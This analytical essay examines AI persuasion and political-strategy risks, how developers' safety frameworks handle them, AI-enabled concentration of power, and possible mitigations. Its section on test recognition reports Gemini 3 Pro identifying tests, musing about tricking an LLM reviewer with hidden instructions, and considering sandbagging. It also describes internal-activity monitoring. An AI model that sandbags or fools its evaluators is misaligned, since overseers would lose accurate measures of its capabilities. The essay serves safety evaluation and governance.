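The public record also overstates how often operations fail, because investigators catch clumsy operations more easily than skilled ones. Suppose 90 of 100 operations are clumsy and 10 are skilled, and investigators catch 60 per cent of the clumsy ones and 10 per cent of the skilled ones. The record would then contain 54 clumsy operations and one skilled one, so the skilled share would appear to be less than 2 per cent when it is actually 10 per cent.

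This argument is weak by itself, since it would be just as plausible if there were no skilled operations. Operations have staff, contractors and funders, and some of these people eventually talk. If AI had been secretly swinging national elections for years, some evidence would probably have come out. A few successful operations with a narrow aim, such as influencing a single vote on a regulation, would be much easier to miss.

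### Why the tests could underestimate AI

Experiments may also understate what models can do, in part because ethics rules forbid some of the methods a dishonest campaign would use. Linch compares two uses of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. In OpenAI's own test, the model wrote arguments in the style of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it, and contractors rated them at about the 78th percentile of human arguments. Researchers in Zurich then used the model on the forum itself without telling anyone. According to Linch, it seems to have reached the 98th percentile of real users at changing minds.

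The accounts used false identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers abandoned the study after a public outcry. Linch thinks the lack of ethics makes the study more realistic, because people who use AI for illegitimate persuasion won't follow research rules either. He is right that invented life stories could make a model more persuasive than a controlled experiment would suggest. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make things up, it invented facts, which a listener may find easier to doubt than an account of personal suffering.

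The two percentiles aren't directly comparable. One is based on contractors' ratings of argument quality and the other on the responses of people the model was trying to persuade, and the human comparison groups also differed. More importantly, people who post on r/ChangeMyView are asking strangers to argue with them. The Zurich researchers showed that a model could pass as a person and persuade, but it didn't have to reach an unwilling audience, which is where most of the text-message campaigns failed.

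Campaigns have also been slow to adopt conversational AI. Convos, which supplied the Wisconsin chatbot, worked on 10 campaigns in its first year and by July 2026 had reached about half of its target of 100 for the year. In nearly all cases a person still wrote and sent the first text, and a consultant told CBS News that campaigns were "still very much in the experimental stage". WPSU's *Voters to face unprecedented levels of AI-generated misinformation in 2026* (2025) reports a survey in which 59 per cent of political consultants used AI at least weekly, but most commonly to brainstorm marketing material.

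Slow adoption explains why the midterms produced little evidence of success, but it doesn't show that success will come later. A campaign that could gain several points from a chatbot would have a strong reason to buy one, and the rise in AI advertising from almost nothing to $187 million in two years suggests that campaigns are willing to use the technology. Chatbot avatars of candidates have been around since the 2024 elections, when the Social Science Research Council counted three presidential campaigns that used them, none of which was successful.

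AI companies could avoid the attention problem because people already bring them questions. David Rand, a co-author of the two large studies from December 2025, warns in Futurism's *Based Voters* that a company could meaningfully change minds by building a political slant into its models. If 100,000 people each had a full conversation about the election with a slanted chatbot, the one-in-25 rate would give 4,000 votes instead of 68. But most chatbot users never ask about candidates, and rivals or journalists could expose the slant by asking the chatbot the same questions. Still, a company that controls a popular chatbot has a way to reach voters that text-message campaigns lack, so evidence from those campaigns can't rule out this kind of influence.

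### Advice to a single office-holder

The sceptics' strongest argument, that a mass campaign fails when 98 per cent of people ignore it, hardly applies to strategic advice. A minister who asks a model how to get a bill through parliament is already paying attention. In the car park example, the residents' group knows all nine councillors and can ring them up, so a model could help just by telling the group which undecided councillor to approach first.

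Good advice from a model would also leave few traces. Investigators can find an influence operation through its accounts, posts and repeated behaviour. But a party leader who used a model to plan a leadership contest would make phone calls and offer jobs, as party leaders ordinarily do, and would have good reason to keep the model's role quiet. The absence of famous cases is therefore weak evidence in either direction.

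Campaigns already use AI for parts of this work. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) describes Republicans using a product called Aaru to create simulated voters, ask them about candidates and predict how they will respond to advertisements. Another product, MiroFish, forecasts how events such as the end of a war might change voters' behaviour. Users say that Aaru represents local electorates well and is much faster and cheaper than a poll. These are testimonials about forecasting, so to find out whether such tools improve strategy, researchers would have to compare the decisions and results of campaigns that had them with those of similar campaigns that didn't.

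The chatbot canvasses also involve a little strategy. Convos scores each voter's support for the candidate from 0 to 100, so that a campaign knows whom to contact again and whom to leave alone. Parsi used his scores unusually, personally calling many of the people who disagreed with him most. The software supplied the social information, and he decided how to use it. Such scores could help a campaign even if the chatbot changed no one's mind. However, the 1.7 per cent of people who replied may not be representative of everyone else.

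Part of the sceptics' case also applies to tests of political strategy. Tadepalli sees persuasion as a rare chance to compare test results with reality in a field where success is hard to define, and he expects what happens there to be informative about other such fields. He thinks the persuasion experiments misled people because they removed the hardest part of the job, and tests of strategy may do the same. A forecasting question comes with its terms already settled, and a bargaining game may show every party's payoff. A real adviser has to find out what people want when some of them are lying about it, and then get a busy politician to follow the advice. A model that scores well could fail at either task, and we can't tell from the midterms how often it would.

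Strategic advice may be easier to test in the field than mass persuasion, because its effect should appear directly in a decision. Researchers could recruit residents' groups that each want their council to pass a motion, and give half of them, chosen at random, a model to advise on strategy. If 25 per cent of the motions normally pass and the model raised that to 45 per cent, a trial with about 85 groups in each half would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. To have the same chance of detecting a rise to 30 per cent, the trial would need about 1,250 groups in each half, which is probably too many to recruit. The researchers would then need to repeat the trial with sitting councillors, comparing the model with the councillors' usual advisers.

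## How safety frameworks turn results into decisions

Developers release new models every few months, so they have to judge each one long before a trial with hundreds of residents' groups could finish. Several do this under a safety framework, a published policy that lists dangerous capabilities, sets thresholds for them and commits the company to certain steps when a model reaches a threshold. The thresholds largely determine which test results matter, because a company with no threshold for political strategy may have no rule that requires it to act on an alarming score.

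### What each framework covers

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, sets Critical Capability Levels, at which a model may pose severe risk without added safeguards. The previous version (Google DeepMind, 2025) introduced a level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts over the course of its interactions, and if this would reasonably result in additional expected harm "at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. The company still marks the level "exploratory" and doesn't list the contexts or put a figure on severe harm.

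The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that companies signing the code must always assess. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, shows how a company might comply. It defines harmful manipulation as enabling strategic attempts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large numbers of people or of "high-stakes decision-makers". The code gives companies a shared definition of the risk but lets each set its own risk tiers, so thresholds can differ between companies.

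OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) no longer tracks persuasion. It tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The highest persuasion threshold in an earlier version was a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that OpenAI now handles persuasion through its Model Spec (its rules for how models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

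OpenAI may change this again. The company was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's newsroom page, *Safety*, listed no new version between 7 October and 9 November. The changes the company described in August concern cyber capabilities, monitoring and training, and nothing in them suggests that persuasion will return to the framework.

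Two other developers set thresholds for capabilities close to political strategy. Anthropic compares the results of its simulated influence campaigns with the two tiers described earlier. Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2025 framework, written with the consultancy Concordia AI, sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" as limits a model must not cross.

| Framework | Main risks covered | Threshold closest to political strategy | Consequence |
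|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research and misalignment | Manipulation that changes beliefs and behaviour enough to cause severe harm (exploratory) | Stronger security, plus safeguards and a safety case before external release |
| EU Code of Practice | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation | Set by each company | The company may proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable |
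| OpenAI, 2025 version | Biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, self-improvement | None | Handles persuasion through other policies |
| Anthropic's influence tiers | Influence operations | Tier 2: a deceptive operation run from start to finish with under 10 per cent human oversight | A verdict in the system card |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2025 | Cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, persuasion and manipulation, loss of control | Yellow and red lines for large-scale persuasion and manipulation | Tighter controls past yellow, suspension past red |

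None of these thresholds mentions political strategy. The August 2025 version of METR's example comes closest to covering results from political strategy tests, because it lists concentration of power among the further risks a company should consider. A company could use this to justify testing political strategy, but it could also consider the risk and decide not to include it.

### Whose beliefs have to change

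Google DeepMind's wording clearly covers a chatbot that frightens a councillor into opposing the car park scheme, but it doesn't clearly cover a model that tells the residents' group to approach the long-serving councillor first. The councillors never interact with that model. The residents do, and its advice changes their behaviour, but they aren't manipulated, because they asked for the advice and are free to ignore it.

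Other cases fall in between. A lobbyist might send a minister a misleading letter that a model wrote, or a councillor might read a forum where fifteen invented residents oppose the square. Google DeepMind could count both the minister and the councillor as having interacted with the model, but its published experiments include only people who talk to the model directly. A model could therefore become much better at designing campaigns for others to carry out without scoring any higher in these experiments.

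METR's example uses a broader definition. "Enabling" includes helping a person who does the manipulating, and "high-stakes decision-makers" covers ministers as well as crowds. But the definition still only covers distorting someone's behaviour or beliefs, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The opponents' motion to delay the square for a traffic study needn't distort anyone's beliefs, and neither does offering a councillor a school crossing in return for her vote.

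Leaving those two cases out is sensible, because a safety framework shouldn't restrict help with school crossings. But a president could also use openly stated offers and carefully timed votes to weaken every institution that might remove him. A threshold based on outcomes would cover this. It might apply when a model materially raises the chance that a person or group gains power that elections and courts can no longer take away, compared with what that actor could do using existing staff and tools. This would be harder to test than persuasion, but it would include strategic advice and exclude ordinary bargaining.

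### Misuse by people inside the company

A threshold based on outcomes would still have little effect if it applied only to customers. For misuse, Google DeepMind requires deployment safeguards, such as refusal training and monitoring, only when it releases a model outside the company. It considers the risk of insider misuse at its current levels "effectively addressed by our baseline controls", such as background checks and access restrictions.

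Those controls make sense against a dishonest engineer but do much less against the people *AI-enabled coups* warns about, who have legitimate access and may decide who else gets it. A chief executive can pass a background check and still use a model for his own political ends. The framework's stronger security level adds teams that look for insider threats, but that level is meant to stop people from stealing or altering the model, not from using it.

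The company already accepts that internal use can be dangerous in other ways. Its rules on AI research and misalignment cover "high-risk internal deployments", such as using a model to build security infrastructure. It could extend these rules to internal misuse without creating a new process. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, similarly places protection against misuse under external deployment, and alignment tests and monitoring under internal deployment.

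In Google DeepMind's defence, it describes its position as a current assessment and keeps insider misuse under review. An employee with a persuasive model would also need an audience. But a company with a popular chatbot already has an audience, so this second argument is weakest for the insiders with the most authority.

### Why developers hold back

Google DeepMind gives three reasons for caution about strict rules on manipulation: research on it as a severe risk is "nascent", the harm would develop more slowly than in other areas, and society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. It cites the last two as reasons not to recommend stronger security. Version 3.1 of its framework nevertheless raised the recommended security for manipulation to the same level as for weapons and cyberattacks.

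The first reason is a good reason for a provisional threshold. Researchers still disagree about how far persuasion experiments apply outside the laboratory, and a precise limit could restrict useful models without preventing much harm. That reason is weaker support for having no threshold, because a company that tracks a risk has to keep improving its tests.

Slow harm gives people time to respond. If an influence operation takes six months to build an audience, platforms can remove its accounts and journalists can expose it. People would have less time to respond to a head of government, who might spend years preparing quietly and then act within days. Social defences such as courts, newspapers and independent officials would also be less reliable against him, because he would try to weaken them first.

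OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework because it doesn't fit the framework's definition of severe harm. thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepts that persuasion partly needs a response from society, but thinks OpenAI still has some responsibility. The objection seems fair, because a company can leave the response to society and still measure the capability, and society could use the measurements to judge when a response is urgent.

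### The verdict on Gemini 3 Pro

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) shows how a company applies the manipulation level. As in its larger 2026 study, Google DeepMind tested both propensity and efficacy.

In the propensity test, Gemini 3 Pro talked to a chatbot playing a user who was trying to make a decision. In the control condition, Gemini only had to help the user decide. In the adversarial condition, it had to persuade the user to adopt a set position and could use a list of manipulative tactics. The company counted how often those tactics appeared in these conversations and in records from the efficacy test.

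The efficacy test involved 610 people recruited through Prolific, an online research platform. Of these, 421 were in the adversarial condition, and 189 read cards with common arguments instead. The company compared how the two groups' opinions changed and how willing they were to donate to a related cause or sign a petition.

Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro in both conditions. Both models changed beliefs and behaviour more than the cards did on most measures, but the difference between the models was not statistically significant. Google DeepMind concluded that the results "did not near alert thresholds" and that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the Critical Capability Level. Alert thresholds are slightly below that level, and a model that crosses one may reach the level before the next full assessment.

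Outside testers also sent the model about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy, and found a low rate of overtly harmful responses. This tested what the model would agree to write, so it adds little evidence about how well the model could influence anyone.

The verdict is probably right for the threshold as written. Beating a set of cards is a long way from causing severe harm, and the model appeared in 2025, before the strongest results on simulated campaigns. But readers can't check the verdict, because the company doesn't publish the alert threshold for manipulation. The cybersecurity verdict in the same document is much easier to follow. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, which put it above the alert threshold, but it completed none of 13 more realistic ones from start to finish, which kept it below the critical level.

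The finding of no significant difference between the models is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose the older model changed the minds of 40 per cent of the people who talked to it. Even if 421 people had talked to each model, the study would have had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the newer model had changed the minds of about 50 per cent. It could easily have missed a smaller improvement, and several of those in a row could add up to a large one without any single comparison detecting it.

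### One invented model and three actors

Suppose an assessor has to judge a new model from the following invented results. All but the last row come from versions of the model that rarely refuse.

| Test | With the model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Political forecasting, where 100 is perfect | 70 | 70 for experienced advisers |
| Shift in opinion after a ten-minute conversation | 12 points | 6 for canvassers |
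| Simulated influence campaign run by novices | 26 out of 32 | 10 without the model |
| Simulated influence campaign run by experts | 28 out of 32 | 24 without the model |
| Council motions passed by residents' groups | 40% | 25% without the model |
| Openly deceptive requests refused by the released version | 95% | – |

The outside group in the referendum example gets the most uplift, with its score on the simulated campaign rising from 10 to 26. It still needs just over 40,000 of its 1.04 million opponents to switch. If it texts all of them and 1.7 per cent reply, it has 17,680 people to persuade. Even if the model changes the votes of two in every 25 who reply, twice the rate assumed earlier, the group wins over only about 1,400 people. It seems reasonable to conclude that the model calls for monitoring and strong refusals but is below a threshold for severe harm. That conclusion would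 change if the margin were within about 2,800 votes, since each convert moves it by two, or if the model could win over unions or parties as blocks, which none of these tests measures.

A party campaign gains less, because its experts already score 24. The result for council motions suggests that the model's advice could still help the campaign, but winning an election by better strategy isn't a harm, and rival parties can buy the same model. The assessor could approve this use, subject to ordinary election law and a ban on deception. She should reconsider if one party would get the model a year before the others. She still lacks a test in which experienced campaigns compete, some with exclusive access to the model and others against opponents who also have it.

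The head of government seems to gain least from the model. His advisers forecast as well as it does, and he doesn't need a chatbot to get people's attention, so an assessor who looked only at the scores would probably approve the model for him first.

Suppose someone has an unlawful plan that needs the cooperation of 40 officials. Each has a 5 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others, and one refusal is enough to stop the plan. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13 per cent. If copies of an AI model can do the work of 30 of the officials, the plan needs only the other ten, and the chance that they all comply is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent.

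A model as principled as the average official would also have a 5 per cent chance of refusing. But 30 copies of one model are likely to make the same decision, so the plan would face something closer to one chance of refusal than 30. Its chance of success would be about 57 per cent (0.95 × 0.60), more than four times as high as before, although the model gives no better advice than the people it replaced.

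These figures illustrate the mechanism but don't estimate a real risk, because real officials talk to each other and one refusal often isn't enough to stop a plan. They also show that assessors still need to test which posts the model could fill reliably for months and whether it would object. Until they know, they should conclude that they can't rule out severe harm for this actor.

Google DeepMind divided more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past 15 years into stages and asked experts what each stage had cost and how much of it AI could automate. Researchers could start by doing the same with past seizures of power, counting the people whose cooperation each stage required instead of estimating its cost. They could then test models on equivalent everyday office work, which would avoid asking them to plan a coup.

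The manipulation level would apply in the same way to all three actors, because the 12-point shift in opinion is the only result in the table that bears directly on it. That result matters most to the outside group and least to the president.

### Safety margins

"Can't rule out" is a formal category in some decisions. If Google DeepMind can't rule out that a model has reached a critical level, it applies safeguards as if the model had. It did this with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think for risks from biological and other weapons, and later concluded that the model had not reached the level. Under such a rule, a developer without enough evidence has to apply safeguards, but can avoid them if a better test rules out the critical level.

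The margin between the alert threshold and the level at which severe harm becomes possible has to allow for progress between assessments as well as for errors. Suppose that level is a score of 80. Models gain 8 points between assessments, the test can be wrong by 5, and skilled users eventually get 7 points more out of a model than the testers did. The alert threshold should then be no higher than 60 (80 − 8 − 5 − 7). If a company set it at 75, a model could pass 80 before the next assessment.

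In METR's example, companies fully assess their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and run lighter tests at set points during development. They also define at least one risk tier beyond what their models can currently do, so that they decide on safeguards before they need them.

Companies can also change a threshold. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for weapons, but the more recent Gemini 3 Pro didn't, under a revised framework that Google DeepMind considers better calibrated to real-world harm. The revision may well be an improvement, and the company kept its safeguards in place, but outsiders can tell whether the new threshold is better or just more convenient only if the company publishes both thresholds and scores the same model against each.

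For political strategy, nobody knows what score on a forecasting, bargaining or campaign test corresponds to severe harm, so assessors can't set a threshold by subtracting a safety margin from that score. They can still use a rougher rule, such as requiring a field trial once novices with the model do as well as experts without it.

### Models that recognise tests

No safety margin protects against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Sandbagging is a particular concern for political strategy because the skill includes working out what people want and what they will do next. A model good enough to deceive a minister might also work out that its assessors would release it if it scored low.

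Google DeepMind found several transcripts in which Gemini 3 Pro clearly identified its environment as artificial. In one, it described a task as "likely a test" of whether it would change its own settings. In another, it wrote that its reviewer might be a language model that it could trick with hidden instructions. In a task where it had to avoid detection, it considered sandbagging but chose to pursue its secret goal instead.

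Google DeepMind ran automated checks for sandbagging in every area and found no sandbagging. It also read transcripts by hand, but only for AI research and misalignment, where it found the subtler signs of awareness. The manipulation tests had only the automated checks. Outside evaluators found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google DeepMind thought severe harm very unlikely because the model was poor at stealth and at understanding its own situation, solving one of four stealth challenges and three of eleven on situational awareness.

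Test recognition affects measurements of propensity even if no model sandbags. Suppose a model manipulates users in 10 per cent of ordinary conversations but never when it recognises a test. Testers will measure a rate of 7 per cent if it recognises 30 per cent of tests, but only 1 per cent if it recognises 90 per cent. A newer model could therefore appear seven times safer only because it is better at recognising tests.

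Assessors can check whether a model acts differently when it recognises a test by giving it the same task in two forms, one obviously artificial and one built from real working documents. If it behaves much better in the artificial version, they should trust only the realistic one. To check whether the model is hiding a capability, they can train it on the task and see whether its score rises by more than a little practice would explain. Trials with people also help because the conversations are real, although the model may still guess that it is in a study.

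### What could follow a bad result

The simplest response is a usage rule. OpenAI's limits on political campaigning and lobbying are easy to write, but read literally, they would cover the residents' group as well as a covert operation. A rule against hiding who is behind a campaign would spare more honest users, but it would be harder to enforce because the company would need to know who its customers are and what they do with the text. OpenAI's other approach, the Model Spec, depends on training. An October 2026 update made respect for human agency one of the document's five core values, but CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that current models don't yet fully follow it.

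Monitoring can catch people who ignore the rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which simple detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it writes and pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

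Another drawback of political monitoring is that the company would be reading confidential plans. An opposition leader may reasonably refuse to use a model if its maker can see her strategy and depends on the government for contracts. Political advice also lacks a clear line, like a security boundary, that a model either crosses or doesn't. Monitoring is therefore better suited to finding networks of fake personas than to judging whether a minister's request is part of a power grab.

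Outside auditors could check the judgements that a company makes about itself. In METR's example, they get access to the most capable versions of a model, including versions with few safeguards, and to records of the model's reasoning. This takes time and gives more people access to the least protected version. To guard against concentrated power, auditors would also need records of who inside the company had used such versions, and would need to check whether anyone had secretly trained the model to favour their own interests. The company's leaders shouldn't be able to edit those records or choose an auditor who won't ask for them.

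A company could also prepare a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptably low. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats this as a long-term aim and acknowledges that AI is harder to argue about rigorously than aviation or nuclear power. A safety case for political strategy would have to address the president as well as the outside group. Writing one would take the developer months, much of that spent on tests that don't yet exist, but it would show which claims had no evidence.

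Shared access deals with the advantage of exclusivity. The developer could offer a new model to opposition parties, courts and legislators' staff at the same time as to the government. They could then use it to check the government's arguments and anticipate its moves. More users would mean more opportunities for misuse, so the developer would probably have to share the model as a monitored service, which brings back the problem of confidentiality. The government may also object to sharing a system it uses for defence.

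A legislature could require people to hold certain posts or approve certain decisions, whatever a model can do. This would keep in place officials who might refuse to comply, which sharing wouldn't do. In the example of the 40 officials, if the law kept people in 20 of the 30 posts that the model could fill, the plan would need 30 people to comply, as well as the model, and its chance of success would fall from 57 per cent to about 20. The government would have to pay 20 salaries, and its work would be slower in ordinary times. The rule should also be hard to repeal, since a president with an unlawful plan would have a strong reason to repeal it first.
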